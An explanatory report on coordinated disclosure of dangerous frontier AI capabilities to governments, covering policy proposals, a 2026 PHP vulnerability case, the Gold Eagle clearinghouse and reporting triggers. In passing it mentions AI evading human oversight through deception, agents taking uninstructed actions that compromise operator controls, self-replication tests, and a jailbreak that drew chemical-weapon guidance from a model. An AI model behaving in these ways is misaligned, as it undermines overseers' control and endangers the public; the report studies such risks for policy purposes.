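# Coordinated disclosure of frontier AI capabilities to governments and other third parties

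## From software flaws to model capabilities: where the idea comes from

Coordinated capability disclosure means privately telling parties who can respond what an advanced AI model can do, before the public learns of it. Suppose a developer finds, while testing a new model, that it can break into the control systems of power stations. The developer would first tell a government agency and the operators of those systems, giving them time to strengthen defences before criminals or hostile states get an equally capable model. The idea comes from software security, where researchers have for decades told a program's maker about a flaw before telling anyone else. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) sets out how the practice might work for AI models. The proposal, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is based on desk research and interviews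 with 66 experts, and it covers only US companies, law and government.

### Dual-use capabilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its abilities emerge in training rather than being programmed one by one. They are sometimes unexpected and can go unnoticed for a while. Developers and governments therefore run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including what a determined tester can get out of it with extra tools or training. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the first model to carry out a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Before the model's public release, Mozilla used it to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox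 browser.

Both results draw on the same skill, which makes it a dual-use capability: an ability that could cause serious harm and may also serve defence. (In export control the term has another sense, and covers goods with both commercial and military uses.) For a definition, O'Brien and colleagues leaned on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order, which also obliged developers to report certain test results, concerned models that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It gave three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

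- by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- by enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- by permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

This wording sets no threshold for "substantially", and many of the experts interviewed for the 2024 proposal thought the existing definitions were too vague. A company that cannot tell what is in scope may send the government far too many reports or none. The term "dual-use" also fits evasion of oversight poorly, since deceiving one's overseers has no obvious defensive purpose. The proposal would expand the list to include persuasion and manipulation, long-term planning, and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt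 without human help.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, step by step

Software security has a settled procedure for disclosing flaws. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the handbook of a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a process for reducing the attacker's advantage while a repair is under way. A researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the software. If the vendor does not answer, or if many vendors share the problem, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against others, and builds and tests a fix. Then the parties tell the public, and users install the fix. By custom the vendor has 90 days, sometimes with 30 more, a deadline meant to allow a careful repair while still making the vendor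 hurry.

The repair of two critical flaws in PHP in 2026 went through all of these steps, and several of them went wrong. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server-side language the survey firm W3Techs can identify, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

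In 2024 a developer working through the findings of an outside audit noticed signs that PHP mishandled running out of memory. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* recounts that the work stalled because nobody had yet shown a way to attack through the weakness and each proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs. The security company Calif began a fresh audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August one of its researchers privately reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI, which had found that cause independently, reported it the same day. The PHP team then made the repair its top priority. While it worked, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz each reported another attack route.

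The fix took ten weeks. Before publication, the team gave it to some distributors, companies that package PHP for their own customers, under an embargo that barred them from releasing anything until a set hour. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers appeared on a public forum. According to @IT, the team then moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack code working. At 07:41 UTC on the 21st, the security company Chainguard released repaired software, six hours before most users could get the fix. Anyone could then compare the old and new versions to start looking for the flaw. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo unilaterally, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

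The PHP project's advisory, in its *News Archive* (2026), urged all users to update immediately. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took their websites offline as a precaution. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The procedure partly explains the small number of break-ins, but the flaws also proved harder to exploit on live websites than in a demonstration.

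Landolt and colleagues name three conditions under which this kind of disclosure protects people: attackers don't already know of the flaw, the vendor finishes the patch before somebody else finds it, and working backwards from the published patch to an attack takes longer than it takes most users to update. AI weakens all three because it makes searching for flaws easy for everyone and has cut the time from patch to attack from days or weeks to hours. In the PHP case, the second condition failed on the first day, but no harm resulted because the other discoverer, OpenAI, reported what it had found.

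### What changes when the subject is a capability

O'Brien and colleagues keep the order of the steps in software disclosure but change the participants. A finder, often the developer itself, reports a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably inside government. The coordinator passes serious reports to the defenders who can act on them. In one of their two hypothetical scenarios, a developer discovers partway through a training run that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which verifies the result and takes it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to search infrastructure for weaknesses that need patching. When a hostile state builds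 a comparable model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

This is the case that suits the analogy best. The harm would pass through ordinary software flaws, and those have vendors and patches.

The other scenario, in which a new version of a biological design tool produces workable designs for viruses, is harder to address. Companies that make DNA to order screen for danger mainly by comparing each order with known harmful sequences, but the tool can design proteins that do the same damage and whose sequences look different. The tool's developer can restrict who uses it, but only the DNA companies can close the gap in screening, while health agencies and vaccine makers prepare for what might slip through. The PHP team could write one correction for everybody, whereas this remedy depends on many organisations. Hospitals planning for an engineered disease and grid operators replacing old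 control computers work to budgets and timetables that no AI developer sets. Some capabilities, such as deception and autonomous operation, have no obvious defender and fit poorly within the duties of any existing US agency.

There may be nothing to patch inside the model either. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that dealing with a problem in a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that such models have no sharp line between an exploited and an unexploited state. The paper is concerned with unwanted behaviour. A dual-use capability is even harder to deal with because it is often wanted. If Anthropic had removed Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities, Mozilla would have lost it too.

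Rediscovery also works differently. Once users have installed a patch, it no longer matters how many other people find the flaw. A capability reappears in every new model that reaches the same level, first from rival developers and later, as training gets cheaper, from much smaller groups. In the biological scenario, forecasters expect many more people to be able to get a similar tool in six to twelve months. A finder can keep its own test results secret, but it can't stop other laboratories from making progress, so the deadline depends on them and nobody knows when it will fall.

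Defenders have one advantage with dangerous model capabilities that they lack with software flaws. An attacker who learns of a software flaw can usually exploit it, because the flawed program is already running on other people's machines, but an attacker who learns that a model can design viruses still needs access to such a model. The 2024 proposal therefore requires only that, while defenders prepare, attackers either don't know of the capability or know of it but can't access it. The second protection is lost if the model is stolen or published for anyone to download.

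Landolt and colleagues base their argument on access to new AI models. In their mathematical model of a contest over software flaws, the defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, whereas the attacker needs only a working exploit. If both sides receive a new AI model at the same moment, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. If defenders receive it first, they gain a real lead. The result is theoretical, and the researchers took their estimates of how much AI helps with each step from a panel of language models. Still, it suggests that disclosing a hacking capability differs in practice from disclosing a software flaw, because a warning may be much less useful without early use of the model that prompted it.

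### Flaw reports, incident reports and system cards

Three other kinds of disclosure overlap with this one, and public debate often runs them together.

Flaw reporting concerns a model that misbehaves. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define it more widely, as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ran from 7 fields to 53, and built a tool that can send a single report to several developers and coordinators at once. Flaw reporting also covers jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request,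 with evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent back only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

A report like that describes a failed safeguard, whereas a capability report describes what the model can do without its safeguards. A capability report is worth making even when every safeguard holds, because somebody may steal the model or a rival may release an equally capable one with weaker protection. The same email can report both, since a tester may discover a capability only by jailbreaking the model, but fixing the jailbreak doesn't remove the capability.

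Incident reporting covers events that have already happened. On 16 October 2026 the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which the government now calls "super intelligence" or SI agents. The National Law Review summarises an "SI control incident" as one in which such an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Under the practices, developers should tell the affected parties, meet their legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily share the details with government. Notification can take a long time. OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days after it occurred, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

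A capability report needs no such event and ideally comes before one. Because the definition includes the word "uninstructed", no control incident has occurred when a criminal directs a model to attack a hospital and the model complies, even though the hospital would have had good reason to want a warning about the capability. The agencies' practices also cover near-misses, which brings them closer to early warning, but a near-miss is still an event, and a test can reveal a capability without anything going wrong.

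A system card is a public document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually on release. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, on the day it announced the model. According to the card, outside testers had checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and had found it ineffective at this. If the result had been alarming, attackers and defenders would have learned of it at the same time. Under coordinated disclosure, defenders would get such a result weeks or months earlier, and the system card would come last, as the public advisory did in the PHP case.

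## How a report travels from finder to defender

O'Brien and colleagues built their process to fill four gaps in the American arrangements of 2024. They drew up a provisional list from published documents and took it to the 66 experts, who worked in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The experts' criticism changed the plan so much that the final gaps and recommendations differ substantially from the first draft. Interviews can reveal whether a plan looks workable to the people who would run it, though not how it would perform in an emergency. The four gaps were:

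- evaluation: existing tests may miss dangerous capabilities, and experts don't agree on which results should cause alarm;
- reporting: companies fear leaks and trouble with regulators, many employees and contractors have signed non-disclosure agreements, and no government office had a clear way of taking in voluntary reports;
- coordination: the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received the reports that Executive Order 14110 made compulsory, but it had neither the task nor the resources to pass them round government;
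- defence: no agency clearly owned the response to some risks, such as a model acting on its own.

The process deals mainly with the last three, since O'Brien and colleagues assume that evaluation methods exist and will improve. The coordination gap has widened since they wrote, because President Trump revoked the order that required reporting to BIS.

### From discovery to the National Security Council

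The finder starts the process. In the cyber scenario, the finder is a developer that discovers its half-trained model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer's staff report this directly to the coordinator.

Outside finders have a more complicated route. In the biological scenario, academic researchers testing the design tool before its release discover what it can do. If the law requires developers to report, the researchers tell the company, which tells the coordinator. If the law doesn't require this and the company keeps quiet, the researchers can go to the coordinator through a whistleblowing channel. The same channel could help an evaluator whose client plays down a result, because O'Brien and colleagues found no established way to settle such disagreements.

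The coordinator's staff first check that the finder has put the result in the right category, so that a biological finding doesn't go to a cyber agency. Then they decide how urgent it is. O'Brien and colleagues propose adapting a method that CISA uses for software flaws, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. An analyst answers set questions, such as whether attackers could automate an attack and how badly it could affect the public, and the answers lead to one of four instructions, ranging from "track" to "act". The better-known alternative, a score out of ten, concentrates on technical severity and can leave out how widespread a flaw is. A version for AI capabilities would need agreed orders of magnitude for terms like "high", which one agency might otherwise read as ten expected deaths and another as a thousand.

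Next, the report goes to a working group of agencies, companies and civil-society organisations led by a specialist agency. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively assign biological weapons to the Department of Health and Human Services, chemical weapons to the Department of Homeland Security, nuclear and radiological weapons to the National Nuclear Security Administration, and both hacking and persuasion to CISA. No agency is an obvious fit for model autonomy, so a team inside the coordinator's office would lead that group. The coordinator can send a report to a whole group at once, and the members know in advance who they will be working with.

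In the cyber scenario, CISA repeats the developer's evaluation and then turns to the National Security Council, which has broad powers to coordinate the federal government. O'Brien and colleagues reserve this step for very severe and pressing risks, such as threats of hundreds or thousands of deaths, and leave lesser risks to the working groups. Several of their experts warned that danger may also build up through small improvements, none of which would justify an alarm. In a shorter memo drawn from the same research, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) suggest starting with a "fire alarm" for sudden jumps in capability, followed by continuous monitoring once there is firmer evidence that models threaten national security.

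The developer and the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector use the model to find weaknesses for operators to patch. Meanwhile, policymakers impose security requirements on American developers. A hostile state therefore can't simply steal the capability and needs a year to build its own.

This outcome depends on conditions that no reporting process can guarantee. CISA needs people who can repeat an advanced evaluation, so O'Brien and colleagues ask Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, to build that skill in government. The developer has to lend out a valuable, unfinished model. Operators have to install the patches, which may take them much longer than the model took to find the flaws. If the hostile state caught up in three months instead of a year, the same steps would leave many more systems open to attack.

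Anthropic's handling of Mythos in 2026 followed part of this course without an agreed procedure. The company gave selected defenders early access, but on 12 June the US government forced it to take the model offline, and access returned only on 30 June. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry invented the rules as they went. She says it left little trust between them. An agreed procedure might not have prevented the dispute over how serious one jailbreak was, but it would have given both sides a place to examine the same evidence.

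### What defenders can do with a report

A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. O'Brien and colleagues list possible responses for four groups of defenders.

| Defender | Possible responses |
|---|---|
| Governments | Study the effect on infrastructure; order tests of similar models; use the capability to strengthen defences; require the developer to guard the model better; warn allies; monitor foreign programmes; tighten export controls |
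| AI developers | Restrict or withdraw access; pause training or release; protect the model from theft; lend defenders their expertise and the model itself |
| Computing providers | Protect the models they store; watch for breaches of reporting duties; refuse to host a dangerous model; disable a system that behaves like a computer worm |
| Other companies | Act according to the risk: security firms find and patch flaws, while DNA-synthesis companies develop screening that doesn't depend on known sequences |

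Several of the government responses would need new law or at least a company willing to cooperate. The developer can act faster, but restricting its own model helps only until another company builds a similar one.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a way to lengthen that period. When a model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, its developer stops training it and similar models and does not release them. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause comparable work. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

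Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a contract with one another. They could all hire the same auditor, who would test every company's models and tell the other companies when one failed. Or the law could require a pause, with a regulator deciding when it ends. Alaga and Schuett want legislation eventually, but consider the shared auditor particularly promising as a balance between what is desirable and what companies might accept. An auditor also reduces the risk of breaking competition law, because companies that hear of a failed test from the auditor don't have to discuss their plans with each other. Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts agreements between rivals, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence.

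A pause could make the lucky year in the cyber scenario partly planned, but only among the companies that took part. Alaga and Schuett thought American pauses would be too short for Chinese developers to catch up meaningfully, but they made that judgement in 2023, and governments would have to reassess it for each pause. Companies could also abuse the arrangement by triggering a pause to protect a lead or to catch up. If researchers kept improving their methods on small models during a pause, capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended.

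The greater difficulty for a disclosure system is that a pause penalises the finder. Alaga and Schuett estimate that it could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. If every report led automatically to a pause, developers would have a strong reason to test less thoroughly or play down their results. They could also break a contract and pay the penalty. A very high threshold for pausing, which Alaga and Schuett favour, would limit this problem because most reports would lead to other responses. The rules would also have to let defenders keep using the paused model to find flaws in systems such as the power grid.

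### What a coordinator would cost

O'Brien and colleagues put the coordinator's initial budget at about $8 million a year. Fifteen full-time staff at $400,000 each account for $6 million. Technology and infrastructure add $1.5 million, meetings and outreach $300,000, and training $200,000. The office would process between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, at a cost of $80,000 per report at the lower volume and $8,000 at the higher.

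The budget stays the same, so the tenfold range comes entirely from the number of reports. If all fifteen people each spent 1,800 hours a year assessing reports and did nothing else, they would have 270 hours per report for 100 reports and 27 hours per report for 1,000. Twenty-seven hours may be enough to file a routine result, but it is very little time to judge whether a model could help somebody make a virus.

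The estimate of volume is based on five to ten companies, each testing its models for several capabilities about four times a year. At five capabilities per round, those 20 to 40 rounds would produce 100 to 200 results a year, so developers' routine reports alone would account for the bottom of the range. The rest would have to come from whistleblowers, independent researchers or more frequent testing. Monthly rounds would raise the number of results from developers to between 300 and 600 a year. O'Brien and colleagues expect the public to send more reports of lower quality, and suggest giving trusted finders an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue.

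The estimate also depends on staff pay, which makes up three quarters of the total. The $400,000 figure is for specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. O'Brien and colleagues adapted the budget from CISA's for software vulnerability work, but reports about weapons may need more expensive protection. Hersman's proposal for a classified centre, for example, includes secure buildings, classified computing and staff with security clearances. The $8 million also excludes defenders' spending. In the biological scenario, a military laboratory checks the finding by experiment, and the working group would bear that cost. The $8 million is therefore a reasonable first estimate for receiving and sorting reports, but acting on them would cost much more.

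### The clearinghouse of 2026

The US government set up an AI clearinghouse in 2026, but it handles software flaws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the National Security Agency, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse's tasks are to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, to find and confirm vulnerabilities, and to coordinate the repair of the most important ones.

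On 14 July the White House (2026) launched its AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, and announced that it had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. Officials told reporters that engineers from industry and government would rank and fix the flaws together, but they wouldn't name the companies involved (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that officials also hadn't specified who would oversee daily operations or how the government would protect sensitive data. A later legal summary, Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers.

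CISA and the Treasury released the working Gold Eagle system in August. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens a case for each one that meets the rules of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Those cases go into VINCE, an existing disclosure platform. CISA wanted the extra stage because AI was producing more vulnerability reports than VINCE could handle alone. It also planned to replace VINCE. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* gave 17 September as the launch date and said that CISA would accept vulnerability reports only through the new platform after 17 November.

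Early reactions were mixed. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), published two days after the launch, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank submitting vulnerabilities could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

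Officials base the clearinghouse on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended the same act as a model for capability reporting, because it protects organisations from liability when they share information as it prescribes. Yet Mondaq's summary lists liability and confidentiality among the issues companies should consider before joining. The fears that made up the reporting gap in 2024 have thus reappeared, even though this system has an established law behind it and a much less sensitive subject. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* also ties success to whether industry trusts the system enough to share what it finds.

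Gold Eagle's remit does not cover model capabilities. If a developer's new model finds 500 flaws in hospital software, the clearinghouse can open 500 cases and help the vendors fix them. But the order does not task it with warning hospitals that such a model exists, or that criminals may have an equivalent within months. A finding that a model can design biological viruses is entirely outside its remit. The order separately provides for voluntary government access to models with advanced hacking skills, but has no equivalent provision for biology.

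### Who should coordinate capability reports

O'Brien and colleagues want one office to receive all capability reports, so that finders know where to send them and companies have one set of requirements to meet. The office would need technical expertise, good relations with finders and defenders, independence from both, and very strong security, and no candidate has all four.

Kraprayoon and colleagues chose BIS because it was already receiving reports and its staff knew AI and computer chips from administering export controls. BIS lost the first advantage when the Biden order was revoked. Its export-control role may also make companies hesitate to send it weapons-related findings. Hersman points out that passing on such a finding may break export-control law, with civil or even criminal penalties, so it is safer for a company to stay silent.

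CISA has the most experience of receiving sensitive reports and working with private defenders, and Gold Eagle has added to that experience. CISA's parent department also deals with terrorism, disaster planning and protection against biological and chemical weapons, and can hold advisory meetings in private. Extending Gold Eagle to cover AI capabilities would probably be the quickest option. But it is designed to sort large numbers of software reports, and a small number of extremely sensitive findings would need separate handling.

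The Energy Department has classified test facilities in its national laboratories and close links with the nuclear agency. But according to Kraprayoon and colleagues, the office that would take on the work was much smaller than the alternatives and would need careful planning to do so. CAISI has specialist knowledge of AI, and its parent, NIST, is not a regulator, so companies may worry less about the consequences of reporting.

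A non-governmental coordinator could start work without a new law and could hire people who lack security clearances. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, or the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Either would have trouble handling classified information, and might need protection from competition law if it passed findings between AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already brings developers together, but it depends on them, which makes it a poor judge of how serious their findings are.

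In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators suggested exploring another industry body, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Such centres, usually private, already exchange warnings about cyberattacks within particular industries. O'Brien and colleagues feared that one covering every kind of AI risk would receive so many reports that it would be slow to notice the few that mattered.

Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center, proposed the day after Gold Eagle's launch, addresses the findings that Gold Eagle leaves out. It would be a classified two-way channel between companies and government. Companies would share capability findings, dangerous prompts and outputs, and signs of suspicious users, but no identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Government would share intelligence on what hostile states and groups are attempting, and the two would jointly test models against those threats. The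 centre would start with biological risks and later cover others. Hersman models it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which has legal authority to combine intelligence from several agencies.

This exchange would help most with biology, where a developer can measure how well its model answers questions about viruses but may not know what knowledge a particular weapons programme lacks. To encourage companies to take part, Hersman would bar the use of shared threat data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, protect those that report in good faith, and give them a share in governing the centre.

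The same secrecy would limit what the centre could do. Clearing private-sector staff takes a long time, and only US citizens qualify. As a result, many of the researchers who understand a model best could never see the intelligence about it. Hersman proposes giving them summaries at a lower classification. An independent researcher with no clearance would still need somewhere else to report. Hersman leaves open which agency would host the centre.

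Whoever becomes the coordinator will hold a list of the most dangerous models and what they can do, an obvious target for spies. O'Brien and colleagues cite government clearinghouses as precedents, including FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. FinCEN has disclosed that an intruder gained access to some of its systems, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. A coordinator can reduce the damage from such a breach by collecting only what it needs to rank a report and leaving the technical detail with the working group.

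On balance, CAISI looks like the best place to receive reports, because it understands the tests and has no power to punish the companies that send them. It would need a classified partner for weapons-related findings, and a body like Hersman's could fill that role. Using two offices would be less simple than using one, but CAISI could limit the added complexity by remaining the first contact for every finder and moving sensitive cases into the classified channel before asking for details.

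## What a report contains and what triggers it

When a report arrives, the coordinator's staff need enough detail to judge how serious the capability is and who should hear about it. O'Brien and colleagues offer a tentative list of what finders should send:

- the name and address of the developer, or of the evaluator if a separate organisation ran the tests;
- an identifier for the model, ideally in a standard format;
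- a marking that shows how sensitive the information is;
- all the dual-use capability evaluations that testers ran during training and before release, with the results, the size of the effort and the parties involved;
- current and planned safeguards, including the developer's plan for responding to an incident;
- the computing power, or compute, that went into training: how much, for how long, on which chips, and who supplied them and where.

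The compute figures help defenders estimate how soon others will have the capability. If training took 50,000 advanced chips and three months, few organisations could repeat it this year, but many could if it took only 500 chips.

The testers' personal details and the specifics of the response plan could stay with the coordinator or the lead agency. O'Brien and colleagues also want penalties for missing or inaccurate reports, and a way to check that reports are complete.

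They leave out the model's architecture (the internal design of its neural network), its training data, its training techniques, and its fine-tuning techniques, which adapt a trained model to a particular purpose. Their reason for all four is that the information is commercially valuable and thieves could use it to build a competing system. The architecture and training techniques would help a rival get more out of the same chips. A list of datasets would show a rival what to collect, and for a biological model that list might include data on dangerous viruses. Fine-tuning techniques may be the easiest to copy, because anyone with a downloadable model could apply them without training a new one. Most defenders don't need any of this information. A water company has to know what a model can do to its pumps, but knowing the developer's methods won't help it protect them.

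Excluding fine-tuning details from a report might leave an agency unable to repeat a test. In the biological scenario, for example, the researchers brought out the dangerous ability by fine-tuning the design tool and connecting it to other software. A report can leave out the developer's own methods, but the lead agency should be able to get the testers' method.

### Two earlier proposals

O'Brien and colleagues based their list on two earlier proposals with somewhat different purposes. One of them, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), suggested that leading laboratories voluntarily send "training run reports" to the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. The reports were meant to help officials anticipate new abilities, so that they wouldn't have to make policy in a panic after each launch. A policy manager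 and two specialists would handle the reports.

A training run report combines test results with compute figures and becomes more complete at each stage, from before training until after release. Mulani and Whittlestone would ideally have developers submit it at least a month before training and again at least a month before release. The earliest version could contain little beyond the intended uses and the planned compute, since there would be no model to test. They say giving officials access to the finished model is no substitute because the developer may have run tests that the government can't, officials can't learn some facts just by using the model, and a report can arrive while training is still going on.

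*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report much more, in three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. Only governments would receive the first category, which includes the architecture, data and training methods that O'Brien and colleagues later excluded. Other participating developers and independent experts would also receive the other two categories.

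| Information | O'Brien and colleagues | Kolt and colleagues | Mulani and Whittlestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes | Government only | Yes |
| Architecture, data and training methods | No | Government only | Not requested |
| Intended uses | Not requested | Government only | Yes |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Only those in place during testing |
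| Past incidents and near-misses | Not requested | Yes | Not requested |

The argument for the longer list is that officials can't judge a technology they don't understand. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology in depth. This is a good argument for a regulator, which has to decide whether a developer's precautions are adequate. It is weaker for a coordinator that mainly passes on warnings, because the coordinator would be storing instructions for building a dangerous model without needing them.

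The three categories are also hard to separate, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. In their biological example, only governments would see how well a model performs at general laboratory science, including experimental design. But evidence that the same model can explain how to make a pandemic virus would also go to rival developers and outside experts, because it counts as a risk. They suggest that a developer could share such findings only with certain government bodies, and that should probably be the default for biology.

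### What makes a report due

The trigger is the result, event or date that obliges a finder to send a report. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether it should be a set time, such as a number of weeks before release, or a threshold of capability or risk. They think a threshold may be harder to define.

President Biden's 2023 order used training compute to decide which models developers had to report. At first it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained mainly on genetic sequences with more than 10²³. A developer can work out the compute before training begins, so a report can fall due before anyone has tested the model. But compute is only a rough guide to ability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, an ability that first appeared at 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 5 × 10²⁵ a year later. That is below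 the general threshold, so another developer could reproduce the ability without having to report it.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, keeps the figure of 10²⁶. It adds that a developer must have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect measure and would have the regulator review the figure regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

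A test score is closer to what defenders care about, but developers and governments would have to agree on the test and the score that triggers a report. Some experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues said that one company's evaluation may not transfer easily to another's model. The US government also keeps its benchmark for "covered frontier models" classified, so outsiders can't easily judge where the line falls. A score trigger can also discourage testing. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and Mulani and Whittlestone raise the same concern about their voluntary scheme.

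Another option is to require a report when a model does much better than its predecessor. This catches sudden leaps, even if nobody has agreed on what score is dangerous. But the size of a jump depends partly on how often a company trains models. A developer that trains one every two months will record smaller jumps than one that waits a year, even if both progress at the same rate. A new company also has no earlier model to compare against.

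Reporting on a fixed schedule avoids arguments about thresholds. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports under the Biden order. If findings came up at random during the quarter, they would be reported about six and a half weeks later on average, and some would be delayed by up to three months. That is acceptable for gradual progress but far too slow if a model suddenly becomes able to break into power stations.

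Release is the easiest trigger to identify, but it often comes too late. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) reviewed laws, voluntary codes and company policies, and found that developers often shared information about capabilities only at release. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published its system card 86 days later, on 8 August. Pistillo and Stix consider even the European Union's AI Act too slow because it gives developers up to two weeks to notify the European Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities.

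The voluntary American testing framework of 2026 also ties its timing to a model's release. Developers can hand over a model up to 30 days beforehand, and officials reportedly want it as close to launch-ready as possible, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate picture of what will be released but leaves defenders less time to prepare. Fortune also reports that officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that decide which models the framework covers.

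An incident can also trigger a report. The federal AI task force, which first met in October 2026, has three committees, including one on reporting and response. That committee's leader, Emil Michael, is to develop ways for laboratories to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. These notifications may not cover a dangerous ability that a developer discovers during an uneventful test, unless "other issues" comes to include test results.

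Since each trigger fails in a different way, combining them is safer. Compute and spending can determine which developers have to report. A fixed schedule can set the deadline for routine results, while an alarming test result can require a report immediately. ARI comes close to this arrangement. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework stating which test results or model behaviour require a response, and when it will notify the federal authorities.

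### Reporting earlier signs

If a report is due only once a model can already do something dangerous, defenders start late. Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose reporting "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that the dangerous ability requires. They compare a model to a thief who wants to rob a vault, who must first be able to see or feel it and must also be able to pick locks, which takes good hand-eye coordination. The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to work out how one failure could lead to another.

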